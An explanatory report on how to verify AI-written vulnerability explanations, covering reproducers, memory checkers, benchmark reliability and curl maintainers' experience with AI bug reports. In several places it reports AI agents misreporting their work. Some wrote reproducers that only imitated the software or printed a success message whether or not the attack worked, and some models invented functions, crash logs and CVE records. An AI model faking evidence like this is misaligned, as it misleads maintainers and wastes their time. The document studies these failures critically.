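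The same study includes an explanation that would be wrong even if it were faithful. A program sets aside $2n + 1$ bytes for two copies of a string of length $n$ and an end-of-text marker. The model claimed that a marker inside the string would make `strlen` return too small a length, so that the copying functions would write past the end of the buffer. But those functions stop at the same marker as `strlen`, so the copies fit. Three model judges with access to the code and a reference answer accepted the explanation, while two human reviewers rejected it.

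## Running the code to test the stated cause

Reading the code can show that an explanation is consistent with the program, but confirming that the failure happens requires running the program. A reproducer is an input or script that triggers the reported failure.

Testers often build the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at the first invalid memory operation. It then prints the type of error and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress. An auditor can compare each claim in the explanation with this output.

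### Comparing a crash with an explanation

In this invented example, a photo viewer reads a caption from each photo file. The function `load_photo` rejects captions longer than 127 characters, reserves a buffer, and calls `copy_caption`, which copies the caption into the buffer with `strcpy`. The buffer needs 128 bytes to hold the longest caption and an end-of-text marker, but the programmer reserved only 64.

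A tool flags `copy_caption` with the explanation that a long caption in a photo file can overflow the buffer because `strcpy` has no length limit. A tester opens a photo with a 100-character caption, and the program crashes.

| Claim | Explanation | Test result | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Write past the end of a buffer | The memory checker reports a write past the end of a 64-byte block. | Yes |
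| Location | `copy_caption` | The stack trace shows `copy_caption`, called by `load_photo`. | Yes |
| Trigger path | Long caption in a photo file | A debugger shows that the copied text is the caption from the test photo. | Yes |
| Root cause | `strcpy` has no limit | The tester replaces `strcpy` with a copy limited to 128 bytes, the intended buffer size. The program still crashes. | No |

Three of the four claims match, but the explanation gives the wrong cause. Reserving 128 bytes stops the crash, and `strcpy` is then harmless because `load_photo` never passes on a caption that is too long.

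The result of the last comparison depends on how the tester repairs the stated cause. Limiting the copy to 64 bytes would also have stopped the crash and made the explanation look right, but the program would then cut off captions it is supposed to accept. So a crash that continues after a sensible repair is good evidence that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, while a crash that stops is weaker evidence that it is right.

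Automatic repair systems have the same problem. *ContraFix* (2026), which describes one such system, reports 77 patches that passed a benchmark's tests but were not correct repairs. Of these, 44 were incomplete or blocked only the path the reproducer took, and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. One patch stopped the attack but also rejected valid multi-line headers. Testers should therefore run ordinary inputs as well as the reproducer after a repair.

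The stack trace may also point away from the cause. In one of *ContraFix*'s failures, the program crashed when it used a command buffer that was no longer valid, but the developers' patch fixed an earlier step that should have undone a change.

Sometimes the numbers in a crash record directly support the stated cause. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the image library libtiff. The paper's system found that a program reads the size of an image strip as a 64-bit number, stores it in a 32-bit number, uses the stored number to reserve memory and then copies the whole strip. The strip size in the test file was $2^{32} + 5$ bytes, which leaves only 5 in the 32-bit number. AddressSanitizer reported a write of 4,294,967,301 bytes, exactly $2^{32} + 5$, into the five-byte buffer, so a different cause is unlikely.

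### How often a reproducer triggers another flaw

CyberGym is a benchmark that gives an AI agent a description of a known vulnerability and the vulnerable source code. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw, and the input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined whether the passing inputs from one model, GLM-5.3, triggered the intended flaw, which they defined as the one in the benchmark's own crash report.

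They first compared the error type and the top three project functions in the stack trace with those in the reference report. If all of these matched, they counted the input as triggering the intended flaw. Otherwise, a language model usually read both crash reports and the source code and compared the causes.

GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 of 1,507 tasks. In 89 of those passes (6.9%), the input triggered a different flaw, and in another 10 there was too little evidence to tell.

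Some of the 89 resulted from errors in the benchmark. In 70 of the passed tasks, the description and the patch both pointed to a different defect from the one in the crash report, and the inputs for 28 of these tasks (40%) triggered another flaw. The agent may have followed the description. In tasks where Ding and Wu found no inconsistency, the rate was 39 out of 1,052 (3.7%).

One of these 39 cases involved HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of substitution table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the font reader, where the code used an index without checking it. The input passed only because the fixed version also repaired the use of that index.

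No person independently checked the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Different flaws can also produce matching stack traces. For example, the two null pointer flaws in `nntp_fetch_headers` have the same type and occur in the same function.

A mismatch does not prove much either. Of the 494 passing inputs that needed a closer review, 405 (82%) turned out to have triggered the intended flaw. In one task, the program fails to reject a negative length before reserving memory. If the length is $-2^{31}$, converting it to an unsigned size gives

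$$-2^{31} + 2^{32} = 2^{31} \qquad \text{or} \qquad -2^{31} + 2^{64} = 2^{64} - 2^{31}$$

depending on whether the machine uses 32-bit or 64-bit sizes. The 32-bit program tried to reserve 2 GiB and ran out of memory, while another run produced an error about a negative size. Both errors come from the same missing check.

An input can also trigger the right flaw and still crash the fixed version. In Ding and Wu's review, this happened with 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions. One possible reason is an incomplete patch. In the photo-processing library rawspeed, a patch added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones.

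*PoCo* (2025) points out that the opposite error is also possible. If a flaw requires step A and then step B, a test that only reaches step A may stop working when the patch removes A. The test then looks like a valid reproducer even though it never triggered the flaw.

### What a crash does not prove

A crash proves that some failure occurs in the state the test set up, but not that an attacker can create that state or that the failure matters for security.

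Suppose the developers of the invented photo viewer have corrected the buffer size, so the program is safe. A tester then writes a small program that calls `copy_caption` directly with a 500-character caption. The test program crashes with the stated type of error in the stated function, and replacing `strcpy` with a limited copy stops the crash, so the test seems to confirm the false explanation.

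But `load_photo` is the only real caller of `copy_caption`, and it never passes on more than 127 characters. The test broke a precondition that the program always meets. The stack trace shows the test program calling `copy_caption` directly, without going through `load_photo`.

Automatically written harnesses often cause false crashes. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that one system found 15 real bugs in 11 projects but caused 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called internal functions before the library was in the required state, or passed them invalid arguments such as the wrong buffer size.

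*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that trust was the main concern when its researchers contacted the maintainers of 50 open-source projects. The maintainers had received many reports with convincing memory-checker output, but the fault was in the harness.

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) tries to filter out such cases by replaying each input against the project's unmodified code and requiring the error to occur inside that code. This catches a model that has disabled one of the project's own checks. It would not catch the direct call to `copy_caption`, which crashes inside the project's code because of an argument the test passed.

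Even a reachable crash may not be a security problem. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows in an isolated test that the code breaks a security rule, from a proof of exploitability, which shows what an attacker can do to a deployed system. An out-of-bounds read of a single byte could meet the first standard but be very hard to exploit.

Developers may also disagree that the behaviour is a defect. Maintainers responded to Chen and colleagues about 26 reproduced defects, confirming 24 and declining the other two as intended behaviour.

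### When agents write the reproducers

Coding agents can write reproducers, but they often produce one even when the reported bug does not exist. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 96 true and 96 false bug reports, covering security flaws and other bugs, and asked the agents to produce a working reproducer or say that it was impossible. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%.

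Some of the invalid reproducers were separate programs that imitated the software without running it. Others called internal functions, needed an unrealistic set-up, or failed because of an unrelated error. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl have even received fabricated crash logs. A reproducer is therefore weak evidence until someone reruns it and examines what it does.

AnyPoC adds a separate checking agent that does not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the reproducer. The checking agent states what output would show the bug, reruns the reproducer in a fresh environment and looks for that output. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could create the conditions.

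The table shows results for the half of the reports that came from the projects' bug trackers. The other half is less useful for comparison because its false reports were ones that AnyPoC had already rejected.

| System | Valid reproducer for a true report, out of 48 | True reports rejected | False reports rejected, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 40 |
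| Codex | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 26 | 21 | 47 |

AnyPoC was much better at rejecting false reports, but it also rejected about 40% of the true ones. With Codex, it rejected 68 of these reports, and 21 of them (31%) were true. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) found similar false successes for 20 known Java vulnerabilities. The system accepted 116 reproducers that ran and printed a success message, but 51 (44%) never reached the vulnerable code. One reproducer contained its own copy of the faulty file-extraction logic, and another printed a success message whether or not the attack had worked.

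When the agents also received a likely data-flow trace and had to reach its end point, the share of reproducers that missed the vulnerable code fell from 58% to 33%. Even those that reached it may not all be valid, since running the vulnerable code does not always trigger the flaw.

Chen and colleagues' VulnSAGE requires more specific evidence, counting a flaw as reproduced only if the crash's stack trace includes the reported line or function. The researchers applied it to warnings from five static analysis tools and ended up with 486 possible defects. They could run the code for 154 of these and reproduced 104. Matching the function rules out unrelated crashes elsewhere, but not a different flaw in the same function.

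### Fuzzing the lines that an explanation highlights

Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, used crashes to test a different kind of explanation, which highlights lines of code but gives no written reason. They studied neural networks that output only the probability that code is vulnerable. Separate methods then pick out the lines that most influenced the result, and these methods often pick different lines for the same flaw.

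The researchers used a directed fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs and steers them towards chosen lines. They tested three programs with known flaws (Libxml2, Libming and Giflib) in four steps:

1. An explanation method selects the ten most relevant lines in a function.
2. The fuzzer tries for an hour to reach those lines and cause crashes.
3. A debugger reruns each crashing input and records which highlighted lines the program executes.
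4. The researchers compare those lines with the place where the program crashed, which they call the local ground truth.

They measured distinct crashes per path explored, how often crashing runs hit the highlighted lines, and how close those lines were to the crash. GNNExplainer did best on the second measure, scoring 15.5%, compared with 8.2% for lines chosen at random from functions known to be vulnerable. Most highlighted lines still played no part in a typical crash.

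The results also show that a faithful explanation can be incorrect. An older test checks whether the neural network relied on the highlighted lines by removing them and measuring how much worse it performs. The GradCAM method was among the best on that test for one of the networks. But of the four general methods in the study, it had the fewest hits during crashes, and the lines it highlighted were the furthest from the crash.

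A flaw in Libxml2, CVE-2016-1834, shows why checking the highlighted lines is not enough to test a written explanation. A function counts the characters in a text, and the count can overflow and become negative. The program then reserves too little memory, and a later `memcpy` call writes past the end of it. Flawfinder, a simple rule-based tool, flagged the `memcpy` line where the program crashes, but its message attributed the flaw to an unchecked variable, `len`, which was not the problem.

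The distance measure can give the wrong line a better score. Highlighting the `memcpy` call scores better than highlighting the line where the count overflows, even though the overflow is the reason the buffer is too small.

In later work, *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also studied methods that highlight code, while *Veritas* (2026) comes closer to testing a written explanation. *Veritas* examines compiled programs in a debugger and accepts a finding only if the run supports the reported operation, the way the program accesses memory, and the root cause.

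### When nothing crashes

Many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. In the `publish` example, the program runs normally while one user publishes another user's draft. A test for this flaw needs two accounts and a rule about what each may do, so that it can check whether the program refuses the request. The result is reliable only if the rule is correct, and the site's owners may have intended to let editors publish each other's drafts.

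Memory errors can also go unnoticed if the tester uses the wrong checker. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects overflows but not the use of uninitialized memory, which requires a different tool. The system in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) chooses the checker based on the vulnerability type in the report. If that type is wrong, the checker may miss the real failure.

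A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw does not prove the explanation wrong. *P2Patch* (2026) therefore allows three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive, because otherwise a broken test environment could look like a successful repair. VulnSAGE likewise keeps its original verdict if the program runs without crashing.

Success in reproducing a flaw also depends heavily on the system used. Chen and colleagues compared VulnSAGE with LLM4SA, an earlier system, on 87 warnings from real projects. VulnSAGE made 77 correct decisions and LLM4SA made 75. But when the researchers used each system's findings to build reproducers, they reproduced 25 flaws from VulnSAGE's findings and only three from LLM4SA's. VulnSAGE had recorded more of the conditions for reaching the faulty code and could look up missing details during the attempt.

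Some flaws are difficult to reproduce even with a correct explanation. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that models had much lower success rates with race conditions in the Linux kernel, where the failure depends on the exact timing of two operations. A test for such a flaw could run many times without a crash, which would neither confirm nor refute the explanation.

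## What maintainers found when they checked AI-written reports

Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, often have to check a flag and its explanation themselves. They decide whether the defect exists, whether the stated cause is right, and whether anyone could exploit the defect in practice. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool and code library with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives.

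### Invented functions and crashes

Until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. In 2025, six years into the scheme, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The curl team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities, judged 104 (20%) to be bugs that did not affect security, and marked 11 as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output passed on unchecked. The other 327 were not applicable for various reasons, so most worthless reports in those years either were not written by AI or did not look as if they were.

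Slop then became more common. By mid-2025, it made up about 20% of submissions to curl, according to slides by GitHub, and only about 5% of submissions were legitimate. Stenberg kept a public list of examples, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which includes a report of a supposed buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code.

Stenberg (2026) examines one early report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October. The report named a function as faulty and gave as evidence a session in gdb (a debugger, which lets a programmer pause and inspect a program), a crash, and the contents of the processor's registers. The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the sender or the model had made up the rest. Because there was no defect, there was no cause or severity to assess.

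Searching the code for the function's name is enough to expose a report like that, but others took much longer to check. In his weekly mail *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, Stenberg describes nine submissions in a week, of which the team confirmed one. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and one report was 736 lines long. He notes in *Death by a thousand slops* that his fellow maintainers might have only three hours a week for curl.

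The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Rewards may have encouraged people to exaggerate. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling quotes Stenberg's complaint that reporters twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability. Submissions fell after the bounty closed, although *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* mentions that some slop had already reached the new inbox on GitHub.

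### The change in spring 2026

curl later went back to HackerOne, the platform it had used for the bounty, but without the rewards, as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) notes. The reports returned too, and they were better. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the change to roughly March. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises one of Stenberg's posts, the volume doubled again and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%.

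Most reports still did not describe a vulnerability. In the week covered by *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Stenberg writes that reports at the time tended to describe ordinary bugs or, in several cases, behaviour that the documentation left unclear. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of examining curl's code. According to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced a list of 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a confirmed vulnerability.

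Other projects were still struggling with AI-written reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that some projects were getting hundreds of reports at once. Many senders didn't know enough to answer a maintainer's questions about the reported flaw. The maintainer then has only the model's explanation and has to check its claims against the code.

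### Invented CVE records

In July 2026, invented flaws reached CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A GitHub account had published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database library. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that researchers at the security company JFrog found 54 of the 55 to be completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its CVE record.

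Berger examines six of the SQLite records, all for alleged use-after-free bugs. The researchers compared the claims with the source code of the named versions, built those versions, and ran the supplied test inputs under AddressSanitizer.

| CVE record | Claim | What the source code shows | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | `exprComputeOperands` uses released memory in version 3.41.0. | Developers added that function in 2025, after this version. | Ran normally |
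| CVE-2026-51303 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw. | That version did not change the file in question. | Invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | Two numbered lines show the mistake. | One is a comment and the other requests memory. | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | `jsonBlobEdit` uses released memory in version 3.41.0. | That version has no such function. | Malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51296 | The flaw is on lines 3555 and 3575. | The file has 2,706 lines. | Malformed data |
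| CVE-2026-51304 | The program reads a list after releasing it. | The program clears its pointer to the list straight after the release. | Ran normally |

None of the inputs caused a crash. That alone would not rule out a flaw, but the source code is stronger evidence against one, because a function cannot misuse memory in a version that does not contain it. The evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker, because it comes partly from GPTZero, a program that guesses whether text is AI-generated.

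None of the six reported flaws existed, yet the official entries gave them severity scores between 7.5 and 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat at first scored one of them 10, then lowered it to 7.6. Berger blames the process, because anyone can submit a record through a public form run by MITRE, the organisation that manages the CVE list, and no step requires the submitter to show how to reproduce the flaw.

On the day JFrog published its analysis, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. If so, MITRE may also have rejected the record of the one real bug.

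Invented CVE records could also mislead researchers who build reference accounts from CVE data. But these invented records didn't link to a fix, so a benchmark built from fix commits would have left them out.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

By October, Stenberg no longer called the reports curl was getting "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes them as "typically accurate and correct", though much too long, and says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in recent months, all with some AI involvement. Many included good reproducers, which used to be a hard part of reporting. He thinks AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, but adds that human reporters are too.

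His published figures suggest how the mix has changed.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerability | Bug only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 15% | 20% | 65%, including 2% marked as AI slop |
| 2026, before November | About 15–16% | About 43% | About 40% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines a confirmed share from April with a bug-only share for a longer part of the year. Its last figure is the remainder, which can be high even when reports are "typically accurate" because an accurate report can still be worthless to the project. Some reports are duplicates, since several people now run the same tools on curl, and others describe behaviour that is intended but poorly documented.

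### OSS Scanner's 45 findings

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the test in the last row of the table. OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October, and on 5 November the team received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Each came with a report and a reproducer, and many also had a suggested patch. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote.

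Stenberg posted the 45 findings as public issues over several days, and curl's maintainers assessed them all.

| The curl team's verdict | Findings | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity, as reported | 4 | None reported |
| Vulnerability, but of low severity instead of medium | 1 | Severity |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | Security consequence |
| Not a bug | 3 | Existence |
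| Completely wrong | 1 | Existence and cause |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but the curl team accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. A bounty can't explain this, because curl no longer paid one and had asked for the scan.

The completely wrong finding included a patch that replaced correct code in curl with an inferior version. Applying it would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

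The 36 ordinary bugs often depended on unlikely preconditions. Stenberg describes many of the problems as theoretical because no user had ever run into them. In October, when he announced that curl would handle minor vulnerabilities in public, he had complained about models that combine options in sequences no real application is likely to use. Other bugs produce an odd result every time, so a developer would notice them at once. A reproducer can demonstrate either kind of bug without showing that it puts anyone at risk.

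The team had also decided to gradually raise its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, and it now classes more unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might therefore have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so the 11% is not directly comparable with older figures.

Stenberg did not count how many findings gave the right root cause. The suggested patches are indirect evidence, since a correct patch usually requires a correct diagnosis. Some patches were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a person had to study the long report and write the fix. In those cases, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or the patch may just not have suited the project.

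The same service has found a much more serious flaw in curl. Before curl enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The flaw was one of 22 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release. Stenberg rated it high, a level the project had used only twice since 2021.

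This flaw, too, can be exploited only under certain conditions. The upload has to be about the right size, the attacker has to know what kind of processor the victim's machine has, and the program has to request memory in a particular pattern, which varies between systems. The team thought meeting all these conditions would be extremely difficult in practice, so it did not rate the flaw critical. An attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

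### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

All the checking of OSS Scanner's findings fell to curl's maintainers. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried doing more of it in advance. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

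1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the projects and produced the raw findings.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix. This took about two days per project on average.
4. The maintainers received the surviving findings in private, with the suggested fixes.

The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. The other 44 could have been rejected or still be waiting for a fix, so maintainers thought at least 56% of the reports were worth acting on. A fix doesn't show that the maintainer agreed about the severity, since maintainers can fix ordinary bugs too, as curl's team does.

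If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the raw findings reached a maintainer. The rest were not necessarily false, since some were duplicates. The published accounts do not give the number removed at each step, so readers cannot tell how many were removed because the defect did not exist, the stated cause was wrong or a precondition never held.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before starting a fix, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on the maintainers' limited time.

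FORGE Lab also used the pilot's system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 33 CVE records and 38 accepted fixes from 59 reports. The researchers also built eight working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, which is direct evidence that those flaws have serious consequences. These results are much better than those curl got from OSS Scanner, but they don't show which system is better, because the software and the amount of human checking differed, and the standard for a CVE record may have too.

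### Deciding which findings are real

The Netty maintainer's view seems to conflict with that of Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck is now "assessing which ones are real". He writes that language models are as good at finding flaws as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers can run the models themselves. A stranger's report therefore adds little, because the maintainer still has to check it, and sorting through an inbox is about as productive as sorting through a model's raw output.

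Stenberg's experience supports Valsorda's view. In his October talk, Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Netty's maintainers, by contrast, received findings that other people had already confirmed. Valsorda makes an exception for outside researchers whom the maintainers trust, and the pilot is an example of how such people can help.

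The same talk includes an estimate from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each, without fixing anything, would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

Vague explanations add to maintainers' work. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop about the internet company Cloudflare's experience with these tools, Bourzikas warns that each speculative finding takes up someone's attention even if they dismiss it. An explanation that names a testable precondition, such as a caller that passes an empty address, at least gives the maintainer something specific to check.

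### When a rejection may be wrong

A maintainer's verdict is the best evidence available for most of these reports, but it can be mistaken. One of OpenSSL's maintainers rejected a real flaw because he had confused two functions with the same name. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg writes that he confirmed a vulnerability and then retracted it as "just a bug". The code was the same both times, so either at least one of those judgements was wrong or the case was close enough for reasonable people to disagree.

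Many disagreements are about how people use the software. SQLite's developers say that every vulnerability reported in it requires an attacker who can either run arbitrary database commands or supply a malicious database file. They say few applications allow either, so few are vulnerable. But a website that opens database files uploaded by strangers meets the second condition, so a flaw that most users can ignore could be serious there.

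Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, makes a similar point as a packager, someone who prepares other people's software for a Linux distribution. Whether a bug that makes a program very slow is a vulnerability depends on how people use the program, and a maintainer's judgement does not always match what users expect. Even a maintainer who is right may have little choice but to change the code, because a CVE record with an absurdly high score may already exist, and security scanners will flag the project until the code changes.

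curl's figures also say little about how often AI-written reports are right in general. Stenberg calls its source code one of the most scrutinised in the world. Years of review and automated testing have probably removed many of the obvious and serious flaws, so a new tool will find a larger share of trivial ones there than in a neglected project. curl also has maintainers who can recognise a harmless bug. A small project that received the same 45 reports might have accepted many more of them as vulnerabilities, and perhaps applied the patch that had the problem backwards.
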